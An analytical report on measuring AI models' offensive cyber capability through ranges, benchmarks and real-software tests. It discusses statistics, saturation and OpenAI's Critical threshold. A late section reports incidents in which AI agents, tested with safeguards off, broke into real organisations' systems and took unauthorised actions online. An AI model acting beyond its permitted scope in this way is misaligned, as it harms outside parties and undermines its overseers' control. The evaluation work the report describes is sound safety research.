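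### What a range adds to single tasks

A range tests whether a model can plan an attack, carry what it learns from one step to the next, and recover when something fails. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on separate tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put them in sequence or fix their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests understate the risk. But the failures it describes suggest that these tests overstate it, because a test that hides such failures makes a model look more capable than it is.

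A simple calculation shows how much a long chain magnifies small differences in reliability. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, all equally hard and independent:

| Chance of success at each step | Average steps completed before a failure | Chance of completing all 32 | Same, with a second try at each failed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% | 92% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% | 99.7% |

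The first and last models would score 90% and 99% on single tasks, a difference that a small suite might not detect, but they score 3% and 72% on the whole chain. Recovering from failures matters as much as skill at the individual steps. If the 90% model can retry each failed step once, it matches the 99% model's score without retries.

Real steps vary in difficulty, and a mistake can make later steps harder. Still, the calculation suggests that a range's completion rate can rise from almost zero to almost 100% after a modest improvement in a model. A range scored only by completion may therefore distinguish between models very well for a short time and then hardly at all.

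Counting completed steps gives a more gradual score. In the example, the 90% and 95% models differ by almost seven steps, although both usually fail to finish. But testers can count steps only if they know the route, which usually means they planted it.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI began by adapting public CTFs and later built its own ranges, as Ghanem describes. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network. Cooling Tower is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery. Both networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them.

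AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest.

Progress also rose with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase added roughly the same number of steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. The person running the model needs no particular technical skill to get this gain.

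However, logarithmic gains quickly become expensive. If Opus 4.6 gained the full 59%, it would complete 15.6 steps with 100 million tokens, 5.8 more than with 10 million. If each further tenfold increase in tokens added another 5.8 steps, it would need about 67 billion tokens to average all 32. A larger budget could take a model further into the range, but finishing it at a reasonable cost required a better model.

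The step count also exaggerates how close these models were to finishing. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole range. The remaining ten steps would take the expert about 48 minutes each on average, compared with 16 minutes for the first 22. Two extra steps late in the range may therefore require more skill than two early on. The hours are rough estimates, and AISI later put the whole range at 20 hours.

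Cooling Tower was initially so hard that it didn't separate the models well. The most recent models were the first to complete any steps reliably, but they averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps and never got past the third.

Claude Mythos Preview changed this within months. In AISI's April evaluation, it showed continued improvement on CTFs and "significant improvement" on simulated attacks. A newer checkpoint then completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

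These rates are very uncertain because each comes from only ten attempts. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from 26% to 88%. Expert CTFs had not separated GPT-5.5 from the earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview either. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and the checkpoint scored 68.6%, according to gentic.news.

### Zero Energy

After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI built a series of harder ranges, the hardest of which is Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy is meant to test whether models can find and exploit a way through a network whose builders considered likely threats, submitted the design for security review and did not plant any route for an attacker.

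The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built the network with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the company's corporate, management and research systems are separate, and that the protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that looks for malicious activity on individual machines. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and AISI gave them no further guidance.

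AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't apply to the public versions. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, and some headlines presented that time as typical. The model's median run used 73.1 million tokens, which would have fitted within AISI's 100 million token limit on its earlier ranges.

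Both Astra models seem to have behaved differently because there was no planted route. They formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges and calls it "original and experimental security research", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A planted route can test whether a model recognises and combines known weaknesses, but it gives the model less reason to do this kind of research.

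A configuration error made the range easier than AISI intended by letting the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing ones. The models still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold. The results are therefore good evidence that the Astra models can take over such a network from within, but they show little about whether the models could have broken in.

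The error may also have removed the part of the test that would have distinguished the two Astra models. If one of them had often failed to break in, its success rate would have been lower. In the next version, AISI will test the two starting points separately.

The Astra runs show that Zero Energy can be solved from the more favourable starting point, but it may be impossible to solve from the outside starting point because AISI planted no route.

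Other features made the network unlike a well-run company's. Its software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, and AISI had turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation. No security staff watched for intruders. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. A larger network would give an attacker more ways in but also take longer to search, so the simulated network's small size could have made the test easier or harder.

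These departures may explain an apparent conflict with Irregular's results. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", while AISI describes Zero Energy as a hardened network, and Astra solved it every time. The two organisations tested different targets, and "hardened" covers a wide range of defences, so the results don't contradict each other. But a reader can't judge a model's strength from that word alone.

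AISI had expected the range to remain difficult for much longer. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" the new tests the first time AISI ran them (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). OpenAI had published results for GPT-6 Astra on 1 September, ten weeks before AISI tested its successor, so a model able to solve Zero Energy existed well before the November runs.

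Ranges take so long to build that this is likely to happen again. AISI estimated in February that the time horizon of the best models doubles every 4.7 months, so it would slightly more than double during a five-month build. AISI has since raised its forecasts repeatedly, and Thesis9 reports that AISI sees no evidence of a slowdown. A range that is slightly too hard for the best models when AISI starts building it may be saturated by the time it is ready.

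### A jump from none to all

Zero Energy clearly separates GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-6 Astra, but gives only a minimum for the gap in their ability. Astra's eleven successes in eleven runs suggest a true success rate above 76%, because a less reliable model would do that less than one time in twenty. If Sol had 12 attempts, its rate was probably below 22%. In the logistic model, those limits are about 2.4 units of ability apart.

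Sol's failures also depend on its budget. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

The success rates provide even less information about the two Astra models. A model with a true success rate of 80% would solve all 11 runs about 9% of the time, so one Astra model could still be noticeably more reliable than the other.

Their running times are more informative. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run was 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra's. Individual runs varied widely, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest was 2.9 times as fast as its median. But if running times are lognormal and vary equally for both models, that spread puts the medians about three standard errors apart, so GPT-6.2 Astra is probably faster on this network.

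A time limit would turn that difference in speed into a difference in success rate. If AISI had stopped every run after 20 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra would still have solved the range in at least half of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in no more than half. But the success rate would then partly measure efficiency, as a score under a tight token budget does.

Repeating runs on Zero Energy gives a better estimate of a model's reliability on that network, but 12 runs there can't replace one run on each of 12 networks. If a model happens to be unusually good at one technique that Zero Energy requires, every run will benefit. AISI describes Zero Energy as significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say by how much, so the two ranges don't yet form a scale.

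The result is much more useful for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under OpenAI's safety framework, one sign of "Critical" cyber capability is devising and carrying out a new attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. AISI says its results support OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical". That support depends on what counts as "hardened" and on how much the configuration error helped the models.

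AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models so far. It plans to test other companies' models, and the range may still help rank those that fall between Sol and Astra.

### AgentCyberRange and CyScenarioBench

A suite with many networks can produce intermediate scores even if each network is either mostly solved or mostly unsolved. *AgentCyberRange* has 156 machines across eight ranges, as well as 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. Of the machines, 113 are decoys that play no part in the attack, and models wasted much of their effort on them.

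The best of six systems, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks on average. Hints raised the scores to 33.0% and 46.3%. Web vulnerabilities were harder to find when they lay deeper in an application. GPT-5.5 found 35% of those that required two interactions to reach, but only 11% of those that required six.

These scores leave plenty of room, but the results varied considerably between attempts, as four of the systems show on the network tasks:

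| Model | Single attempt | Average of three attempts | Solved at least once in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.2% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 19.5% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 12.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

Based on a single attempt, Kimi 2.6 would have tied with Opus 4.7, and Qwen 3.7 Max would have beaten both. Averaging three attempts instead puts Opus 4.7 second and Kimi 2.6 far behind. The figures for Opus 4.7 exclude 12 runs that it refused to continue.

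The published percentages are consistent with a total of 41 scored targets, of which GPT-5.5 took 13 on average and Opus 4.7 about 6. Targets on the same network are not independent, because a model often has to take one machine to reach the next. GPT-5.5's lead is large enough to be credible, but the order of the models behind it is much less certain.

The time limit also kept scores down. Each task stopped after two hours or a fixed number of steps, which was 500 for the network tasks. GPT-5.5 used an average of 85 minutes on those tasks, and the slowest system, running GLM-5.1, used 111. Even the fastest successful run on Zero Energy took more than five hours, so every Astra success there would have failed under a two-hour limit. The low scores on *AgentCyberRange* show that its tasks were hard for these models under this limit, but the scores may rise considerably with a longer one.

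Its grader also undercounts some of what the systems can do on the web tasks, because it gives credit only for vulnerabilities on the suite's list. The tested systems found others, including some previously unknown ones, but these did not raise their scores.

On CyScenarioBench's ten scenarios, the gap between the two OpenAI models was smaller than on Zero Energy, which separated them completely. GPT-5.6 Sol's average success rate was 27%, and GPT-6 Astra's was 59%. Astra also solved one scenario that no earlier OpenAI model had solved.

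If the ten scenarios were equally hard, those averages would put the models 1.4 units apart. Zero Energy ranks the models in the same order but suggests a gap of at least 2.4. Mixed difficulty probably explains part of the difference, because scenarios that both models solve, or that neither can solve, add nothing to the gap. Astra may also have improved most at the experimental research that Zero Energy required.

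CyScenarioBench was more informative than Zero Energy for comparing strong models in late 2026 because average scores on it were still below the maximum. That advantage is shrinking, since Claude Mythos 5.2 has reached 76.3%. Even the benchmark's long scenarios may be short compared with real operations. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, which extends the company's scoring system from single tasks to whole scenarios, points out that an expert may need weeks or months to complete an operation.

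### Active defenders

Most ranges leave out the people and programs that would try to stop an attacker. After Claude Code solved all the attack chains in RAND's re-test, Sperisen and colleagues argued that evaluations must include environments with active defenders, not only CTFs and passive vulnerable systems. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges.

An active defender responds to what the attacker does, for example by closing a connection or removing access. Zero Energy had automated protection on individual machines, but no person or AI system investigated alerts and responded to them. Its results therefore can't show whether the Astra models would have gone unnoticed, or kept their access once noticed. Attacks that take a median of 15 or 43 hours give defenders considerable time to react.

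Adding defenders could also make saturated ranges informative again. GPT-6 Astra scored perfectly in every domain of Irregular's Atomic Challenges except evasion, so a range that requires attackers to avoid detection should be harder to saturate than one that doesn't.

*AgentCyberRange* offers early evidence of how models handle defenses. Several ranges include antivirus software or decoy services that raise an alarm, and in some, an AI agent plays a defender who reacts to suspicious activity. The tested models could adapt when antivirus software blocked them, but they repeatedly set off the decoys and left warnings in the logs, which real defenders might have used to find them. A score based only on captured machines would not reflect this weakness unless the defender acted on the warnings.

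A security vendor has also run 20 experiments in which AI agents imitated five known hacking groups and AI defenders tried to stop them. Outcomes differed between the two networks used. In all ten runs on a simulated enterprise network, the attackers compromised between 2 and 12 machines. Five attackers, two defender models and two networks account for all 20 runs, so apparently every run had a defender. The experiments therefore show that the defenders did not fully protect the enterprise network, but not how much they helped. Measuring that would require running the same attackers on the same networks without defenders.

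The main drawback of active defenders is that they make evaluations harder to repeat. A score depends on both the model and the defender, so a model's success rate can fall because the defender got better. To compare a new model with an old one, a tester has to keep the defender unchanged or rerun the old model against the new defender. An unchanged defender will gradually fall behind those that real companies use. If the defender is a commercial AI model, its developer may update or withdraw it, and the tester may then be unable to repeat the original experiment.

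Intermediate success rates also require more runs. If a defender reduced two models' success rates to 50% and 70%, a tester would need about 45 runs of each model for that gap to reach the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 45 runs would cost about $7,600 for one model on one network, excluding the cost of running the defender.

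## Real software, devices and live targets

Simulated networks leave out much of what surrounds a real target, including the defences that come with a commercial product. Testers have tried to get closer to real attacks in three ways. Some put real products in a laboratory and measure whether models can break into them. Others have models search software already in use and count the previously unknown vulnerabilities the models find. Testers have also given agents open internet access, because a human attacker would have it. Only the laboratory tests give every model the same target, starting point and goal.

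### How FrontierCyber works

Irregular's FrontierCyber is the most developed of the laboratory tests. Irregular defines each challenge by its environment, objective and configuration. The environment is the system under attack, such as a phone, a router or a database. The objective is a security outcome, such as reading a protected file or keeping access after a restart. The configuration is what the model starts with, including its tools, credentials, information and budget. All three are the same for every model, but each model chooses its own route to the objective. To keep conditions equal, Irregular needs racks of devices and a reliable way to reset them between runs.

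Small changes to the environment, such as installing a default app or switching on a service, may open or close an attack route. A result therefore applies to the configuration tested and not to the product in general.

Recovering the hidden flag is enough to prove success. Unlike in ExploitGym, no judge has to decide whether a model used the intended vulnerability, because the task has no intended vulnerability.

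The drawback is that Irregular has no reference solution to prove that a challenge is possible. A fully updated phone, for example, may have no flaw that an attacker can reach from the starting position. FrontierCyber's effective ceiling is therefore unknown. Some challenges use older software versions with known vulnerabilities, which the model still has to work out how to exploit. Irregular labels these challenges separately because they don't test vulnerability discovery.

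Before any model runs, Irregular predicts whether each challenge will be Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. It considers how readable and exposed the code is, how closely researchers have already examined it, how many steps an attack will probably need and how strong the defences are. For a phone, Irregular starts from the score of comparable software and adjusts it for the type of access, the objective and the device's settings.

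Irregular also records partial progress, using markers that show when a model has reached information it shouldn't have. For example, it may install an app with an unusual name on a phone. A web browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are installed, so if the name appears in the reasoning of a model that has only browser access, the model has probably found a flaw. Experts review such cases with help from an AI scoring agent, which Irregular calibrates against the experts' grades. Measuring partial progress could help distinguish between models on challenges that none of them finishes.

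### GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol

Irregular ran both OpenAI models on the same version of FrontierCyber:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

The overall gap is 5.7 standard errors if the challenges are independent. They probably aren't, because Irregular combines the same environments with different objectives, and exploiting one flaw in a database might solve several challenges. But even if the challenges came in groups of four that a model always solved or failed together, the gap would be 2.9 standard errors. FrontierCyber clearly separates these two models, and it may have room to separate stronger ones, since 140 challenges remain unsolved.

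The results by difficulty band are harder to explain, because Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges when its success rate should have fallen as difficulty rose. In the logistic model, if Hard challenges were 2 units more difficult than Easy ones, an AI model that solved 14% of the Easy challenges would solve about 2% of the Hard ones, but Sol solved 17% of them.

Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, but this could be chance. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, they fit a split of 43 Easy, 106 Medium, 70 Hard and 7 Elite challenges. With that split, the gap between Medium and Hard is a little over one standard error, and other splits that fit give much the same result. The gap between Easy and Medium is almost four standard errors. The predictions therefore identified a group of easier challenges for Astra but did not separate Medium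 from Hard. They did not separate the three levels below Elite for Sol.

One possible reason is that Irregular's criteria describe what makes a system hard for a human expert. A large, complicated program takes a person a long time to read, but it may also give a model that reads quickly more flaws to find. The bands may also contain different shares of challenges with known vulnerabilities. Or some challenges in every band may be much easier than predicted, and Sol may have solved mainly those. We can't tell from the success rates alone which explanation is right.

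Irregular describes a model's capability as the highest difficulty level it can reach. By that standard Sol and Astra are tied, because both solved some Hard challenges and no Elite ones, but Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges overall. Irregular advises reading results across the whole suite because individual difficulty predictions can be wrong. These results suggest that the predictions for whole bands can be wrong too, so for now the total number of challenges solved is more trustworthy than the highest band reached.

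The score of zero on Elite challenges is also weak evidence of a limit, because there are only seven of them, according to OpenAI. A model with a 35% chance of solving each one would fail all seven about one time in twenty.

### Why the date is part of the score

Real systems change as makers patch their software and researchers publish previously unknown vulnerabilities. Irregular therefore ties every result to a snapshot, a dated version of FrontierCyber that holds the challenges, software versions, configurations and scoring rules constant.

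Even a snapshot doesn't keep difficulty constant, because public knowledge about the software grows. Irregular warns that a June run of one model is not comparable to a September run of another on the same snapshot. A vulnerability that was unknown in June may have a published description by September, and a newer model may have trained on it. Comparing models therefore requires running them on the same snapshot at the same time.

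Astra solved 38% of the challenges in one snapshot. Suppose it would solve only 30% in a later one because makers had patched some of the flaws. If a new model solves 45% of the later snapshot, its lead over Astra's old score is 7 points, but its lead on the same snapshot is 15. Irregular would have to run Astra again to measure that lead, which costs money and is possible only while Astra is still available.

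Testing also uses up vulnerabilities, because Irregular reports the ones that models discover to the makers of the affected products. Once a maker fixes a vulnerability, models can no longer exploit it in the latest version, and a challenge that uses an older version becomes a test of exploiting a known flaw. This slows saturation, because the targets become more secure as the models improve. But it may also make more of the challenges impossible, and nobody can count how many are.

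### Counting discovered vulnerabilities

The most visible evidence of a model's ability outside the laboratory is the number of vulnerabilities it finds in widely used software. The main example is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which led to the sharp rise in recorded vulnerabilities in April and May 2026. Epoch AI expects the figures for these months to rise further because vulnerabilities take time to enter the public record.

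The rise doesn't show how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models, because Project Glasswing's usage credits paid for extra searching and OpenAI was funding a similar effort. To isolate the model's contribution, someone would have to run an older model on the same code with the same budget.

Reports from the organisations that took part are favourable, but most don't show what each model contributed. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, credited frontier models with a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but that figure covers OpenAI's models as well as Mythos Preview. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but didn't find that it had discovered any new kinds of vulnerability.

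Some evidence also suggests that older and smaller models were already good at this. The startup AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program without being told where to look.

Curl, a widely used library for transferring data, is a better test. It is among the most heavily audited programs, and its maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four others that were false. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this to suggest that earlier models had already found what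 Mythos Preview could find.

But the curl result can't show that Mythos Preview was no better than earlier tools. If curl had only one or two vulnerabilities left, even a perfect model could have found no more. We don't know how many vulnerabilities a real program has, so finding few may mean that the model is weak or that few exist. A suite with a very low effective ceiling would have the same problem.

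Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview is very good at finding vulnerabilities, but that its advantage over earlier models probably lies more in judging which discoveries are serious and in raising fewer false alarms. These skills can matter a great deal because people have to check every report, but a raw count of vulnerabilities doesn't measure them.

Discoveries are still strong evidence of a model's capability, because a model that finds a real, previously unknown vulnerability in current software can't have memorised the answer from a published description. But a list of discoveries doesn't include failed searches, so it gives no success rate. Irregular adds that the results depend on the choice of software, timing, tools, operator and luck, and that testers can't reuse a vulnerability as a fresh task after disclosure.

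### OpenAI's Critical threshold

For some decisions, evidence that a model can do something matters more than a precise score. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs, includes a "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model can reach this level in either of two ways:

- It can find unknown vulnerabilities of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them, without human intervention.
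- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from beginning to end against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

Puzzles can't show that a model meets either condition. Puzzle designers plant a weakness and make sure the puzzle can be solved, whereas the threshold concerns systems whose makers have tried to remove every weakness. Tests based on known vulnerabilities use real software, but someone else has already found the flaws. Such tests can help show that a model is below the threshold, but only until models saturate them. OpenAI used its internal CTFs and CVE-Bench to assess the lower "High" level, then retired both because they were saturated.

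OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI tightened security around the model and paused any internal work that didn't meet the new requirements. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

The most direct evidence came from laboratory tests that OpenAI ran on a widely used browser and an operating system. Astra had the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the problem). Human experts supervised the runs for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

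Astra found several unknown vulnerabilities in each target. It built a working attack on the browser in 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that the version it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. At their request, Astra adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. Its attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. Astra also found and used two unknown vulnerabilities during OpenAI's refreshed version of ExploitBench, which tests the exploitation of known ones.

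These results are good evidence that Astra can break into some hardened systems by itself. The experts did intervene by asking it to try the public release, but this changed the target without telling Astra how to attack it. The results are weaker evidence that Astra can break into "many" such systems. OpenAI describes successes against two hardened targets, gives no success rate and doesn't say how many systems would count as "many". It is also withholding the products' names while their makers fix the flaws, so outsiders can't yet judge how well protected the targets were.

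Irregular's tests covered many more systems, but there were no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. One of Astra's successes in those tests was against part of a browser with a standard protection turned off, so it would not have been a complete attack on a browser with ordinary settings. The difference from OpenAI's results may come from the budget, the number of subagents or what each organisation means by "hardened". AISI's later result on Zero Energy supports OpenAI's decision under the second condition, but Zero Energy is a network built for testing.

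OpenAI didn't need to settle all of this before strengthening its safeguards. It had begun to do so when it could no longer rule out the Critical level, which is sensible if underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it. But the threshold does little to distinguish the strongest models, because GPT-6.2 Astra has the same rating as GPT-6 Astra, and any stronger successor would have it too.

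### Agents that acted outside their tests

Tests of such capable models can also cause harm. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that agents had acted against real outside systems during cyber tests run with the models' usual safeguards off.

After OpenAI reported that its models had compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which a model might have had internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, among transcripts that its first search had missed. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusions,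 so evaluators cannot rely on outside complaints to discover such incidents.

AISI's *Incident Report* concerns 122 runs by seven models in a comparison of two cyber ranges. In ten of these runs, an agent took actions on the internet that AISI had not authorised, some of them aimed at real people. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused harm. Nine of the ten were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, and the other was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35.

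AISI's 8% rate is far higher than Anthropic's, but the two measure different things. AISI's comes from one difficult test with internet access, while Anthropic's covers a large and varied set of runs in which the model might have had internet access. AISI's runs also weren't independent, because some agents found and reused material that earlier ones had left online. This makes the rate less certain and could distort comparisons of the models' abilities, since a later agent might benefit from an earlier one's work.

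The tests also differed in whether internet access was intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes its first three incidents to an error in the setup of a test environment at its partner, Irregular. OpenAI (2026) reported a similar incident at Irregular involving OpenAI's models. AISI had deliberately provided access so that agents could download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

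The task's difficulty may also have contributed. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the limits AISI had set. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to exceed such limits, though some agents did so even with correct instructions. This complicates efforts to stay ahead of saturation, because harder tests are more likely to include tasks that a model can't solve legitimately.

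### What changed in test design

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. AISI paused its highest-risk ones and committed to controlling internet access more tightly, monitoring runs as they happen and reassessing how it designs tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, reports that the institute had made these changes and could resume most of its testing. Internet access, previously standard in its cyber tests, now requires a specific justification.

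Other organisations made similar changes. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026), Anthropic added real-time monitoring and isolated its test environments more strongly. OpenAI planned to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, when it allows internet access and when a tester should stop a run.

AISI is also adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. These should prevent the kind of error that affected some of its runs, but they can't work in the same way for tests with no intended route, such as FrontierCyber and Zero Energy, which are valuable largely because they have no planted solution. For such tests, evaluators have to rely more on containment and monitoring.

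Monitoring also creates a scoring problem. If a monitor stops a run because the agent has gone out of bounds, the tester has to decide whether to count the run as a failure, leave it out or start again. If AISI had stopped all nine of Mythos 5's out-of-bounds runs, counting them as failures instead of successes would have lowered the model's success rate by 21 percentage points. As with refusals, a report needs to give the number of stopped runs and explain how the tester counted them.

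### Realism without open internet access

Real attackers can download tools, read documentation and look up recently published vulnerabilities. An agent without internet access has to rely on what the model learned in training and what the tester has installed, so its score may understate what an attacker could do with the same model.

Restricting access does prevent models from looking up solutions. AISI hopes to keep some of the realism through detailed network controls, which can allow some connections and block others. The effect on scores will depend on what the controls allow. A model's score may drop little if it can still get the tools it needs, but more if it would have searched for recent research.

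Clearer instructions might also help. Anthropic thinks its incidents would probably not have happened if the prompt had explained which systems were part of the test. Professional security testers work under similar limits, so such instructions don't make a test artificial, although a criminal would ignore them. But instructions work only if the model follows them, and AISI holds that good containment should not depend on that.

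Realistic simulations can make it harder for a model to know where the test ends. In Anthropic's incidents, the instructions had told the models that everything was simulated. Test networks often include realistic details, so a system that looked real could still have been simulated. The three models reacted differently when evidence appeared that their targets were real, and only the newest one stopped. Three incidents are too few to show a trend, but Anthropic wants models to stop in that situation. The same caution could lower scores on tests such as FrontierCyber, where a model might stop because the phones and software are real.

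Removing open internet access changes a test's environment more than its target. Irregular tested Astra on real software and devices without public internet access, and Astra still found previously unknown vulnerabilities. OpenAI allowed web access in its browser and operating system tests, but experts supervised the runs, which lasted many hours. Providing the same supervision for all 226 challenges in FrontierCyber would be expensive.
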